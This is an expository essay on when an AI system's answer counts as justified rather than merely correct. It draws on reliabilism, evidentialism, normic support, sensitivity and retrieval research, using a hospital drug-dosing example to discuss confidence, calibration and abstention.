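# When an AI system is justified in answering: evidence, confidence, abstention and epistemic authority

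## Correct answers and justified answers

Epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge, distinguishes whether a belief is true from whether it is justified, meaning that the person who holds it has a good enough basis for it. Neither guarantees the other. The same distinction applies to answers from AI systems such as chatbots and search assistants. *New sources of inaccuracy* (Shao, 2025) cites a survey in which at least 46% of Americans reported using AI tools to look for information. Whether they should believe the answers depends partly on how often the systems are right, which researchers routinely measure, and partly on the basis for each answer, which is harder to establish.

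Take a hospital assistant, a program that answers drug questions for the staff. A doctor asks it for the maximum daily dose of fenfluramine, a medicine for two severe forms of epilepsy, for a patient who takes no other drugs and whose kidneys and liver are healthy. The right figure, according to the review *Fenfluramine for seizures in Dravet syndrome and Lennox-Gastaut syndrome*, is 26 mg. The assistant might arrive at its reply in any of four ways:

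- (a) It finds the current guideline, which lists 26 mg, and answers "26 mg".
- (b) It has no guideline and nothing else to go on. It produces a number of the sort that usually follows such a question, and the number happens to be 26.
- (c) It finds the current guideline, but the printer has set a 3 in place of the 2, and it answers "36 mg".
- (d) It has nothing to go on, produces a number, and the number is 36.

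| | Answer from the current guideline | Guess |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | (a) | (b) |
| **False** | (c) | (d) |

An accuracy score groups the answers in this table by row, giving a point to (a) and (b) and none to (c) and (d). Justification groups them by column, with (a) and (c) in one and (b) and (d) in the other. From here on, a justified answer means one given on a basis good enough to support it at the time, whether or not it proves true. Philosophers disagree about what counts as good enough, but hardly anyone would count a bare guess. *The Analysis of Knowledge* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001) gives the example of a man named William who flips a coin and is sure, on no particular basis, that it will land tails. The coin does land tails, so his belief was true, but it was only a lucky guess.

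Misprints like the one in (c) do happen. *A critical look at the national essential medicines list of India 2003* found the inhaled drug beclomethasone listed at 250 mg instead of 250 micrograms. A journal's *Erratum* (2018) corrected a case report that had put an infant's quinidine drip at 10 mg per kilogram per minute instead of 10 micrograms. Both doses were a thousand times too high, and a pharmacist who saw such a dose would have reason to stop, because much else that she knows counts against it. She might well miss a 36 printed for a 26. A guideline is therefore a good basis for an answer only while no other available evidence counts against it, and (c) belongs with (a) because its misprint is small.

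The difference between the columns affects later answers. Correcting the page would lead the assistant in (c) to give the right dose from then on, but it would not help in (d). The answer in (b) looks perfect in the log, but the assistant will probably get the next question of that kind wrong. A long enough test would expose an assistant that always guessed, since few guesses at a dose are right, but it would not identify a single lucky guess among well-founded answers.

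### How a language model produces an answer

An assistant of this kind would today run on a large language model, a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The program picks one of the likely candidates, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. In a first stage called pretraining, developers adjust the model until it predicts an enormous body of writing well. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that this writing gives the model only examples of fluent language, with no labels marking statements as true or false. Large models seldom misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but a model can't work out a pet's birthday, however skilled it is with patterns, because the date doesn't follow one.

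In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace the errors to fitting a model to the distribution of language, whatever the model's design. A sentence with the wrong date is just as good English as one with the right date. Kalai and colleagues reject the idea that the word-by-word procedure is to blame, pointing out that any human speaker also produces one word at a time.

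Developers then train the model further, often with people's ratings of its replies, partly to reduce such errors. This training does reduce them, but it does not give each answer a record of its source.

Many systems add retrieval, a search step that finds documents relevant to the question and adds them to the model's prompt before it answers. This is how the assistant in (a) and (c) gets its guideline. Retrieval gives an answer an identifiable source, but that source may be a poor one. Shao recalls that in February 2025 Google's AI Overview, the machine-written summary in its search results, presented as fact an April Fool's item about microscopic bees powering computers. Like the answer in (c), that answer was based on a document, but a joke article is a much poorer basis than a hospital guideline, and one would hesitate to call the answer justified.

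Having a good document in the input does not by itself make an answer justified. The Stanford entry describes Ingrid, who ignores excellent evidence that a neighbourhood is dangerous, then comes to believe it is because a black cat crosses the street. She has good reasons for her belief but does not hold it for those reasons. An assistant could likewise have the correct guideline in its input and still produce "26 mg" from word patterns that would have yielded the same number without the guideline.

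None of this shows in the wording. Versions (a) and (b) can be identical, because a model learns best the regularities that make sentences fluent, and it applies them equally to a dose with a source and a dose without one. *The Polite Liar* (2025) imagines a model that answers 50 questions, reports 70% confidence on each and gets 35 right. Its confidence matches its accuracy, but every reply takes the form "The answer is X", so a reader cannot tell that about three in ten will be false. Developers could train the same model to state answers plainly above 90% confidence, qualify them between 60% and 90%, and admit doubt below 60%. Its wording would then give readers some information about its confidence. Without such training, tone is a poor guide to accuracy, but people still rely on it. Shao reports research in which users based their trust in AI on fluency, tone and perceived authority,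 often overlooking accuracy.

### The terms

A **hallucination** is a plausible, confidently stated falsehood produced by a language model. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. All three gave wrong answers: "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", the name of an investment fund, and "Perfect Guard Group Buy". The definition depends on whether the answer is true, so in the hospital case it covers both false answers, including the one based on the misprint, but not the lucky guess.

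Other writers define a hallucination as output that has no grounding in the training data or the prompt, a common usage that the 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues mentions. That definition excludes the answer from the misprinted guideline and arguably includes the lucky guess. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* reserves the word "confabulation" for answers produced without enough knowledge to support them, which tend to be arbitrary and to change when someone repeats the question. This is close to what "guess" means here, since an answer is a guess because of what lies behind it, whether or not the machine feels unsure.

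**Abstention** means declining to give an answer, whether by saying "I don't know" or by asking for missing information. A person shown the letters PGGB with no context would probably ask where they came from, which would count as abstention. In the 2025 preprint, the researchers asked a model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. Over three attempts it answered 3 July (or 7 March, if the month comes first), 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

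**Confidence** is a number between 0 and 1, treated as the system's probability that its answer is correct. A confidence of 0.7 in the answer "26 mg" means an estimated 70% chance that the dose is right. The number may come from the model's written estimate, its word probabilities or another method, and the choice of method matters a good deal. The definition of hallucination refers instead to a confident tone, which has no fixed connection with this number.

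**Calibration** is how closely confidence matches the frequency of correct answers. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* gives the example of a weather forecaster, who is well calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. One wet afternoon neither confirms nor refutes the forecast. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, so a single reply about fenfluramine can't be called calibrated or miscalibrated.

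An **epistemic authority** is a source so much better placed than a given person to answer a given question that the person has reason to defer to it, that is, to adopt its answer because it gave that answer. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) uses a fuller definition from the philosopher Christoph Jäger. The source must be in a much better position than the person within some domain, at that time and for some goal, such as gaining true beliefs. It must be able to help the person toward that goal because of that position, and the person must correctly believe that it is able and prepared to help.

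The standard example is a patient who accepts a doctor's diagnosis. Authority in this sense is a relation, and Lange contrasts it with expertise, which requires someone to surpass most of the community. A second-year medical student may be an authority for her grandfather on how to take his tablets, but not for anyone on the ward. Instruments fit this notion awkwardly. People rely on clocks and calculators but, as *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) observes, do not usually treat them as authorities as they do a clinician.

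### Where the uncertainty comes from

A system may lack a good basis for an answer because of its own limits, a problem with the question, or the limits of human knowledge. The right reply differs in each case.

Kalai's birthday is a gap in the system, because he knows the date but the model had no access to it. A search might find the date, and if it does not, "I don't know" is the honest reply. OpenAI also mentions limited reasoning as a reason small models cannot answer some questions. This is also a gap in the system, since a more capable system could work out the answer to the same question.

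The doctor's question about fenfluramine would have been incomplete without the details about the patient. The maximum is 26 mg a day for most patients, but 17 mg for someone who also takes stiripentol and clobazam, two other seizure medicines, and 20 mg for someone with severe kidney impairment who does not take stiripentol. An assistant could know all these figures and still have no justified answer to "What is the maximum dose?" if it didn't know which one applied to the patient, so it should ask for those details.

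*PassiveQA* (Baidya, 2026) gives a legal example in which a user asks a system whether they are entitled to redundancy pay. The system finds the correct clause and replies that yes, employees qualify after two years of continuous service. The user has worked for only fourteen months, so the answer is wrong for them even though the document is correct and the reply is faithful to it.

There are also questions that nobody can answer. The Stanford entry notes that if someone flips a coin and never checks how it landed, it may be true that it landed heads even though nobody can tell. Unsettled scientific questions are a less artificial example, and Shao observes that AI tools often answer those too. Neither a better search nor a question to the user will help, so the useful reply is that the answer is unknown. But that reply is a claim about the world and needs its own basis. A system can say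 "I don't know" merely because it found nothing, but it needs some evidence that competent people have looked before it says "nobody knows".

A single confidence score does not distinguish these situations, since any of them can produce a low score. Baidya therefore objects to systems that simply abstain below a cutoff. When the user could supply the missing fact in a sentence, such a system refuses a question it could have answered with that fact. For this reason, researchers often study one source of low confidence at a time. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses only questions with verifiable answers, so that when a model abstains, the reason is its own insufficient support for the answer.

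### Truth, the system's entitlement and the user's

The same researchers begin with a case involving only people. You have been injured in an accident and want to know how long you have to file for damages. A friend tells you confidently that you have a year. If the friend knows the law only from television dramas, they should have said "I don't know". If they have just filed a case of their own in the same court, the answer might be reasonable, especially if the deadline is close and you cannot afford a lawyer. If they are a corporate lawyer who handles billion-dollar mergers but has no licence in your jurisdiction, they may break professional rules by answering at all.

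Which friend you ask affects whether that friend was entitled to say the deadline is a year, but not whether it really is. Zong and colleagues say this entitlement depends on who is speaking, what the answer rests on and what is at stake. (The lawyer's licence is a matter of professional rules, which a lawyer could break even with excellent evidence.) A listener can also be entitled to believe something the speaker was not entitled to say. You may not be able to tell which of your friends has experience of the right court, and most people would believe the corporate lawyer, with some reason, since lawyers usually know more about deadlines than their friends do.

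The middle question, "Was the system entitled to answer?", is shorthand here for a question about the answer's basis. Some writers would object to applying it to a machine. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that language models do not form beliefs, weigh evidence or have anything at stake, however much their output resembles human judgement. If so, a model cannot be entitled to anything in the way a friend can. The objection has force against careless talk of what a model "thinks", but it does not affect the four hospital cases. Cases (a) and (b) differ in whether the number came from a reliable document, and we can establish that without deciding whether the assistant believes anything.

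Either the doctor or the assistant can have good grounds for an answer when the other does not. Suppose the assistant has given her sound doses from the guideline for months, but today its search fails without any sign on the screen, and it makes the lucky guess of "26 mg". She has decent grounds for believing the answer, although the system had none for producing it. Now suppose the search works and the answer comes from a correct guideline, but the pharmacy has warned her that morning about several wrong doses from the same assistant. Lange counts evidence of recurring errors among the reasons not to defer, so she ought to look up the dose herself before she signs the prescription, even though the answer is true and well founded.

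## Why a low error rate is not yet a justification

The doctor trusts the assistant because its doses have been sound for months. Some philosophers think a reliable process is enough to justify a belief. Alvin Goldman set out this view, called process reliabilism, in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979). Conee and Feldman, who argue against it in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998), summarize it as the claim that a belief is justified if and only if it comes from a process that reliably leads to true beliefs.

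Goldman argued from examples that the beliefs we call unjustified come from processes that often lead to error, such as wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation, while those we call justified come from processes that mostly lead to truth, such as perception, memory, introspection and good reasoning. The simplest explanation is that a belief is justified because the process that produced it tends to lead to truth. This also covers people who can't give reasons for their beliefs. A woman who recognises her sister's voice on the telephone can't say how she does it, but she is hardly ever wrong, and it would be odd to call her belief unjustified.

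Reliabilism also explains why justification is worth having. *Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) borrows the example of an espresso machine. A bad machine may make one good cup by luck, and that cup is as good as one from a reliable machine, but only the reliable machine is likely to make another good cup tomorrow. Similarly, the assistant's "26 mg" is equally correct whether it came from luck or from the guideline, but only using the guideline makes the next answer likely to be correct.

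Durán and Formanek are mainly interested in computer simulations, which run through so many steps that no human being could inspect them all. If we had to check every step before believing a result, nobody could justifiably believe a climate model. They propose **computational reliabilism**, on which a researcher is justified in believing a result if a reliable simulation produced it. Support for the simulation's reliability comes from outside the computation, and they list four sources of it:

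- verification and validation, which check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements;
- robustness analysis, which checks whether differently built models agree;
- the history of successes and failures with such programs;
- expert knowledge, which they consider weak on its own.

Durán has since extended the view from simulations to other algorithms. It suits language models well because nobody can follow the billions of arithmetic steps behind an answer either.

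Under computational reliabilism, a low error rate is only part of what justifies relying on a system's results. For Goldman, a reliable process justifies a belief even if nobody knows that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek add that a researcher who relies on a verification procedure must have reasons for thinking that it works. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* similarly argues that organisations can't simply assume that the results of the systems they use are correct, because an error could have serious legal and moral consequences.

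### The rival view: fitting the evidence

In *Evidentialism* (1985), Conee and Feldman held that a belief is justified for a person at a given time if and only if it fits the evidence the person has at that time. The same goes for disbelief and for suspending judgement, so someone whose evidence is evenly balanced should suspend judgement.

Good evidence usually leads to true beliefs, so the two theories agree about most cases. They disagree about Norman, a character Laurence BonJour invented in *Externalist Theories of Empirical Knowledge* (1980). Norman has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it or that anyone could. One day the power leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. The belief is justified according to Goldman's formula, but to most people it looks like a hunch that Norman shouldn't trust.

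The opposite case is equally difficult for reliabilists. Suppose someone has altered every dose in the hospital's copy of the guideline by an amount too small to notice. The assistant reads the guideline as carefully as before, but its answers are now almost always wrong. An evidentialist can say that the answers are as well supported as before, because the evidence has not visibly changed. A reliabilist seems forced to say that the answers are no longer justified.

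A definition from William Alston, which Conee and Feldman use, offers a possible solution to this problem. Under this definition, a process is reliable if it would yield mostly truths across the situations we typically encounter. Whether reading a guideline is reliable in the hospital with the altered copy then depends on which situations we count as typical. It is reliable if we count hospitals in general, but not if we count only this hospital this week.

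An evidentialist can treat an error rate as evidence. If the doctor has seen test results in which the assistant was right 95% of the time, those results support her belief in its answer. But she has to weigh them with everything else she knows, including what sort of question she has just asked.

### Which rate applies to a single answer?

Suppose testers put 1,000 questions to a system, with these results:

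| Questions | Number | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-documented facts | 900 | 891 | 99% |
| Obscure facts | 100 | 59 | 59% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

Suppose someone now asks the system about an obscure fact. Its 95% accuracy on the whole test would suggest an error one time in twenty, but its results on obscure questions suggest two in five. The 95% also depends on the mix of questions as much as on the system. If half the questions had been obscure, the same system would have scored 79%. This matters in a hospital, where doctors tend to remember the common doses and look up the rare ones, so their questions would more often be about rare doses.

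The 59% rate for obscure questions may be the right one to use, but the same question can also belong to a class with a different rate. Suppose it is about a drug, and the system got 196 of the test's 200 drug questions right, or 98%. Both rates are correct, and the question belongs to both classes. We could instead use the rate for obscure drug questions, but suppose the test had only ten of those and the system got seven right. That class fits the question better, but ten cases are too few to estimate the rate well. A system that was right only half the time would get seven or more out of ten about one time in six.

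An error rate is computed over a set of cases, called the **reference class**. A single answer is either true or false, and it belongs to as many classes as it has properties, such as the class of answers given on a Tuesday. Someone therefore has to choose a class before applying its error rate to that answer.

Conee and Feldman call the same difficulty in reliabilism the **generality problem**. In their example, a woman looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and sees a maple tree. The process that leads her to believe it is a maple can be described as a visual process, as judging trees by their leaves, or as identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction (the window pane). Judging trees by their leaves is probably very reliable, but identifying them behind solid obstructions is generally very unreliable, since most solid obstructions are opaque. Until reliabilists specify which type of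 process determines justification, their theory doesn't imply whether her belief, or anyone else's, is justified.

If we choose the process case by case, we can easily pick whichever one gives the verdict we already favour. Conee and Feldman compare this to claiming that "the suitable type" of horse wins races, then deciding after each race which type was suitable. They therefore want a general rule for choosing the process. The rule must give sensible verdicts without relying, even implicitly, on a judgement about the quality of the evidence, because that would turn reliabilism into evidentialism.

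A reliabilist would naturally reply by choosing a narrower class. Going from 95% to 59% was plainly an improvement that any competent tester would have made, but the reliabilist still needs to say where to stop narrowing.

One rule is to define the process as narrowly as possible, counting only cases with exactly the same causes and the same output. The assistant that had no guideline guessed "26 mg", which is the right dose. Whenever the same prompt leads through the same steps to "26 mg", the answer is true, so the guess has a 100% success rate and counts as justified. The "36 mg" from the misprinted guideline has a rate of 0% and counts as unjustified. On this rule every true answer about the dose is justified and every false one unjustified, so the theory no longer separates a lucky guess from a well-founded answer. Conee and Feldman describe a man who counts the notches along the edge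 of a leaf, divides by six and gets nine, which he has decided is the magic number for elms. If only elms have that many notches, the narrowest process is perfectly reliable, and the rule makes his belief that the leaf came from an elm as well justified as a botanist's.

James Beebe proposed a more careful rule, which is to stop at the broadest class that no statistically relevant factor would divide further. Dutant and Olsson (2013), in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, proved that this rule either fails to pick out a definite class or makes reliability equivalent to truth. The second outcome can arise in our example because something distinguishes the 59 obscure questions the system got right from the 41 it got wrong, even if it is only the names in them. If such differences count, we are left with one class at 100% and another at 0%. Dutant and Olsson considered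 several repairs, including a restriction to natural kinds, and found serious problems with all of them.

A tester can avoid the collapse by using only factors that she fixed in advance and that hold up on new questions. This is good practice and gives useful predictions, but it does not single out one class as the correct one, because a hospital and a quiz show might reasonably choose different classes. If we ask why she sorted answers by whether they came from the current guideline and ignored the day of the week, the obvious reply is that a guideline is good evidence about doses. A reliabilist may object that guidelines are good evidence only because they are usually right. That may be true, but "usually" refers to another rate, which also depends on the choice of class.

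Durán (2025, *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*) tries to answer a different worry from Paul Humphreys, who thought a single terrible error could be reason enough to stop calling an algorithm reliable, even if it left the overall error rate almost unchanged. One example is a face-recognition program that places an innocent person at a crime scene. Another is the guidance software failure that led the Ariane 5 rocket to destroy itself about 37 seconds after launch. The software tried to store a number for horizontal velocity in a space too small to hold it. Engineers had reused the software from Ariane 4, where it had always worked, without properly checking it against the new rocket's flight dynamics.

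Durán replies that errors of this kind occur when one of the supports for the algorithm's reliability was inadequate, incorrect or missing, as the check on the reused software was. That seems right about Ariane, and it keeps the link between reliability and justification. But the justification then depends on the checks behind the software's record rather than on the record itself, which was excellent but came from flights by a different rocket.

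### The lottery argument

Suppose we could settle on a class of cases, and the system turned out to be right in 99.99% of them. The lottery argument is meant to show that no such rate, however high, is enough by itself to justify an answer.

Suppose a lottery has sold a million tickets, one of which wins, and the draw has taken place but nobody has announced the result. The chance that your ticket lost is 99.9999%, yet many people would think it wrong for a friend who knows only the odds to tell you flatly, "Your ticket lost." According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms*, Timothy Williamson and John Hawthorne explain this reaction by saying that one should assert only what one knows, and your friend doesn't know that the ticket lost.

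Now suppose the friend reads the winning number in a newspaper, and it isn't yours. Newspapers misprint perhaps one number in ten thousand, so she is a hundred times more likely to be wrong than when she relied on the odds alone. Yet nobody would now object if she told you that you had lost. Also, if the odds alone justified her in saying that your ticket lost, they would justify her in saying the same of every ticket, although she knows that one of them won.

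The lottery case is a problem for reliabilism because believing that any given ticket lost is a more reliable way to form beliefs than eyesight. A reliabilist can answer that the belief is justified and that only stating it flatly is inappropriate. Igor Douven and Jennifer Lackey defend rules of assertion that also permit the statement, so they have to explain why it sounds wrong. I don't expect the lottery to settle what "justified" means, because people's reactions to belief are less firm than their reactions to speech. But language models mostly do make flat statements, and the comparison is fair for those.

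Martin Smith offers an explanation of the difference in *What Else Justification Could Be* (2010). In his example, a computer picks its background colour at random when it starts, red one time in a million and otherwise blue. Bruce, who knows nothing of this, sees a blue screen and believes that it is blue. He might be hallucinating or misled by the light, and the chance of that is surely greater than one in a million. Someone in the next room who believes the screen is blue, knowing only the odds, is therefore less likely to be wrong than Bruce, but Bruce's belief seems to be the justified one. Smith's explanation is that if Bruce were wrong, something such as a fault in his eyes would have to explain the error, whereas the person next door could be wrong just because red happened to come up.

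Smith calls the kind of support Bruce has **normic support**. Evidence gives a claim normic support if it would be abnormal for the evidence to hold and the claim to be false, meaning this would need more explanation than if both were true. The newspaper gives this support to "your ticket lost", but the odds do not.

Suppose a user knows only that a system is right 95% of the time. If its answer to her is false, it is one of the fifty wrong answers she should expect in every thousand, and nothing more needs explaining. Her belief in the answer therefore lacks normic support, and would lack it even if the system were right 99.99% of the time. The assistant that reads the guideline does have normic support for its answer, because a wrong dose would have to be explained by a misprint or a misreading. The answer "36 mg" had this support even though a misprint made it false. Smith's account therefore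 groups the four hospital answers by column, which is how justification should group them.

A track record can still contribute indirectly, as evidence that a system has a mechanism for getting answers right. When a pocket calculator gives a wrong sum, we look for a fault, because long experience has taught us that it has such a mechanism for sums. A record of that kind would give a user more than the odds that an answer is correct. A drawback of Smith's view is that it sometimes favours the source that is more often wrong. Someone betting her savings on the colour of the screen would do better to rely on the odds than on Bruce.

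### Would the answer have been different?

Lawyers face a similar puzzle. A bus injures a pedestrian at night, and the only evidence is that the Blue Bus Company runs 95% of the buses on that road. Most people would be unwilling to hold the company liable on that figure alone, but they would be much more willing if a witness who is right about such things 95% of the time said the bus was blue.

In *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012), David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher trace the difference to **sensitivity**. A belief is sensitive if the person would probably not have held it had it been false. If the bus had belonged to another company, the witness would probably have described it differently, but the Blue Bus Company would still have run 95% of the buses. They think courts should care about sensitivity because of incentives, not for the sake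 of knowledge. If courts decided by market share, careful driving would do little to protect a company from losing. That reason does not apply to an assistant's answers about a drug such as fenfluramine, because drugs do not respond to incentives.

The test itself carries over to AI systems. If the maximum dose had been 20 mg, the guideline would have listed 20 mg, and the assistant reading it would have answered "20 mg". The guessing assistant would still have answered "26 mg", so it fails the test. An answer from training can also pass. If Paris were not the capital of France, millions of pages would read differently, and the model's answer would very probably be different too.

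An error rate does not show which kind of answer a user has received. Suppose a program that checks pairs of drugs for dangerous interactions is tested on 1,000 pairs, of which 50 interact. If it replies "no interaction" every time, it is right on 950, the same score as the system in the table. Because its answer does not depend on the drugs, it is no better as evidence about a particular pair than the company's share of the buses is about a particular bus. Another program with the same score might give answers that do depend on the drugs, as the witness's report depends on the bus.

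The answer based on the misprint had normic support but was not sensitive, because the assistant answered "36 mg" when that was false. A false answer fails this test however good its basis, so sensitivity is a poor definition of a justified answer, though it is a useful test of whether a true answer was lucky. Sensitivity is also no help in mathematics, because there is no situation in which 17 times 23 isn't 391, so we can't ask what a model would have answered in one.

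### Plausibility in place of justification

Unlike all these accounts, *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* denies that some answers from a language model are better founded than others. It argues that a model picks likely continuations and has no separate procedure for picking true ones, so plausibility takes the place of justification even when the answers are accurate. On this view, a lower error rate would not provide justification, and neither would retrieval, because it makes a system more convincing without bringing it closer to knowledge.

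A reliabilist will reply to this argument with an externalist view of justification, on which a belief can be justified by something the believer cannot inspect. A thermometer has no beliefs and never evaluates its readings, but a nurse who reads 39°C on a reliable one is justified in thinking that the patient has a fever. Humphreys's definition of a knowledge-giving instrument, which Durán quotes, requires only that the output be accurate and come from a process that yields a high proportion of accurate outputs.

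The reply succeeds against the claim that no answer from a model is ever better founded than another. A model's correct answer about a well-documented fact is hardly a coincidence, because the fact is why people wrote what they did in the texts the model learned from. The paper holds that a model's outputs match the facts only when the probabilities happen to coincide with them or when something external constrains the model. That description fits obscure facts much better, since the model may have seen one mention of them or none.

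The paper's stronger point is that a search engine gives users documents to compare, whereas a chatbot gives them a finished answer with no sign of doubt or of conflict among the sources. The nurse knows what thermometers are good for, but a person who receives a single fluent sentence often can't tell whether her question is one of the 900 that the system handles well or one of the 100 that it doesn't.

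### Could a language model know anything?

Even a justified and true answer may fall short of knowledge. Edmund Gettier made this point in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963), and philosophers call such examples **Gettier cases**. In one of them, a man mistakes a dog in a field for a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. He is right, but only because there is a sheep behind the dog, out of his sight. A similar case could arise in the hospital if the guideline misprinted 26 mg as "36 mg" and the scanning software, which almost never makes mistakes, misread the 3 as a 2. The assistant would answer "26 mg". That answer would be true and would come from a normally dependable reading of a good source, but it would be true only because two errors cancelled out.

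Whether a model can know something therefore depends on what knowledge requires beyond truth. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) worked out what five philosophical definitions of knowledge would each require of a language model, and asked philosophers and computer scientists whether they agreed with the definitions.

| Knowledge is ... | What a model would need | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
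|---|---|---|---|
| true belief | high confidence in the fact and all that follows from it, with no contradictions | 49% disagree | 52% agree |
| justified true belief | high confidence in the fact and a rationale for it | 47% agree | 57% agree |
| basic, with no simpler parts | the fact in a store of known facts | 84% disagree | 57% disagree |
| true belief reached through intellectual virtue | high confidence that comes only from aiming at the truth | 62% agree | 57% agree |
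| belief that helps in making correct predictions | probably being right about the fact and what relevantly follows | 60% disagree | 36% disagree, 31% agree |

Of the philosophers, 54% said language models don't know anything now and 11% said they do, while the computer scientists split almost evenly, 31% to 34%. More respondents in the second group thought such models could know things in theory, 55% compared with 24% of the philosophers. Only about 38 of the 105 respondents were computer scientists, so one person's answer shifts that group's figures by nearly three points. The answers also date from 2024 or earlier, and opinions may have changed as the models have.

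Fierro and colleagues applied some of the definitions to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, using the fact that platypuses are mammals. The model answered that platypuses are mammals and have fur. It also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not, which together imply that platypuses are not mammals. The model therefore did not know the fact by the strict standard in the first row, but it did by the looser standard in the last row, since it is mostly true that mammals don't lay eggs. The strict standard seems too demanding, because plenty of people who know what a platypus is would also say that mammals don't lay eggs.

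The model also passed the test for justified true belief. When asked to explain step by step, it listed the features of mammals, matched them to the platypus and noted the exception. Fierro and colleagues point out that someone has to verify such steps before they count as a justification. Even correct steps may not be enough, because the model answered "yes" before it was asked to explain, and a sound explanation produced afterwards does not show that the first answer was based on it.

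## The evidence and reasons behind an answer

The model explained why platypuses are mammals only after it had answered, so the answer may have been based on something else. Philosophers call the link between a belief and the reasons for which someone holds it the **basing relation**. Ingrid's belief lacked this link to her evidence about the neighbourhood, because she ignored that evidence and trusted the black cat.

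On the usual causal account, a belief is based on the evidence that produced it or sustains it. Keith Lehrer challenged this in 1971 with the case of a lawyer whose tarot cards convince him that his client is innocent of a murder. Because of the cards, he rereads the file and finds a complicated but sound argument for the same conclusion. He can see that the argument is sound, yet only his faith in the cards keeps him convinced. Lehrer thought that the lawyer knows his client is innocent. Many philosophers disagree, because the lawyer would have gone on believing it whatever the file contained.

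The causal account is easier to apply to a machine because a tester can alter a document, repeat the question and see whether the answer changes.

### What an answer can rest on

A language model's **weights** are the numbers that developers adjust during training, and they are all the model keeps of the text it learned from. An answer from the weights alone can be well founded if the fact is well documented, but nobody can tell from the weights which texts the answer came from or whether those texts are out of date. When the model retrieves a document, readers can check where the information came from and whether it is out of date.

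A tool result is the output of a program the model calls, such as a calculator or a search of patient records. If the hospital assistant sends a blood result to a program that estimates kidney function, the accuracy of the estimate depends on both the program and the number it receives. If the blood test is from last year, even a correct formula gives a precise figure for the patient's kidney function last year, which may have changed since.

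Many models also write out intermediate steps, called a **chain of thought**, before answering. These steps can combine facts the model already has, but they add no new facts about the patient. To find the maximum dose for someone with kidney disease, the assistant might need a table from the guideline, an estimate of kidney function and a reasoning step to pick the right row. An error in any of these would leave the answer without proper support.

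### From question to citation

The system tested by Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, shows how retrieval usually works. A search program compares the user's question with short passages from Wikipedia and returns the 30 that match its words best. A second program reorders them, and the top five go into the model's prompt along with the question. The model then writes an answer and marks which passages support which phrases. Support can fail at each step:

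| Step | What can go wrong | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Question | It omits a fact on which the answer depends | The doctor does not mention that the patient takes stiripentol |
| Search | The passages do not settle the question | The search returns a page on side effects |
| Answer | The model misreads the passages or goes beyond them | The page lists 20 mg for severe kidney impairment, but the assistant answers "26 mg" |
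| Citation | The cited page does not support the claim, or had no influence on it | The link leads to a page about epilepsy that lists no doses |

None of these failures guarantees a false answer, since the assistant might find only the page on side effects and still produce the right dose from its weights.

### When the documents do not settle the question

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls retrieved text sufficient if it contains enough information for a definite answer. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that he took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend. The answer need not be true, so a guideline with a misprinted dose of 36 mg would still be sufficient. The definition is therefore useful for studying justification, and a system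 could apply it before replying, without being told the correct answer.

The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, to sort about 1,450 questions from three public test sets by whether the accompanying text was sufficient to answer them. It matched the human labels on 93% of 115 examples. In one test set, 55% of the questions came with insufficient text. Leading models of 2024 still answered between 35% and 62% of questions correctly when the text was insufficient. Otherwise, they tended to give a wrong answer more often than they abstained.

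Adding documents also made the models abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro dropped from 100% to 19%. GPT-4o hardly changed, from 34% to 31%. Some of this drop is expected, since documents make more questions answerable. But the models also answered many questions for which the documents didn't contain enough information, and Joren and colleagues suggest that the mere presence of text may raise a model's confidence.

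Some of the correct answers in that 35–62% were probably lucky guesses, but not all of them. Guessing would get a question like "Is there a total eclipse in the United States this year?" right half the time. Another question asked which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* had played in the television series *Married... with Children*. The documents listed the film's actresses but not their television roles, so the model had to supply the role from its training. Together, the documents and the model's weights could support an answer that neither could support alone. An answer may therefore have other support when the documents are insufficient.

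A system that abstained whenever its documents were insufficient would therefore lose many good answers. Joren and colleagues instead decided when to abstain by using the sufficiency label together with the model's own estimate of whether it was right. This raised the share of correct answers among those the Gemini, GPT and Gemma models gave by 2–10%. It could not remove every error, because the models also made mistakes when the text was sufficient, sometimes by failing to combine facts from separate passages.

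### Facts that only the user has

The system could not have learned from any search of the law that the worker asking about redundancy pay had served only fourteen months. Baidya proposes that a system should list the facts a question requires and check which are missing, then use this to choose between answering, asking and abstaining. The share of facts missing measures how incomplete the question is. For example, if a question names the drug and describes the patient's kidneys and liver but omits her other medicines, one of the four required facts is missing. The system should abstain only if nobody in the conversation could supply the missing facts.

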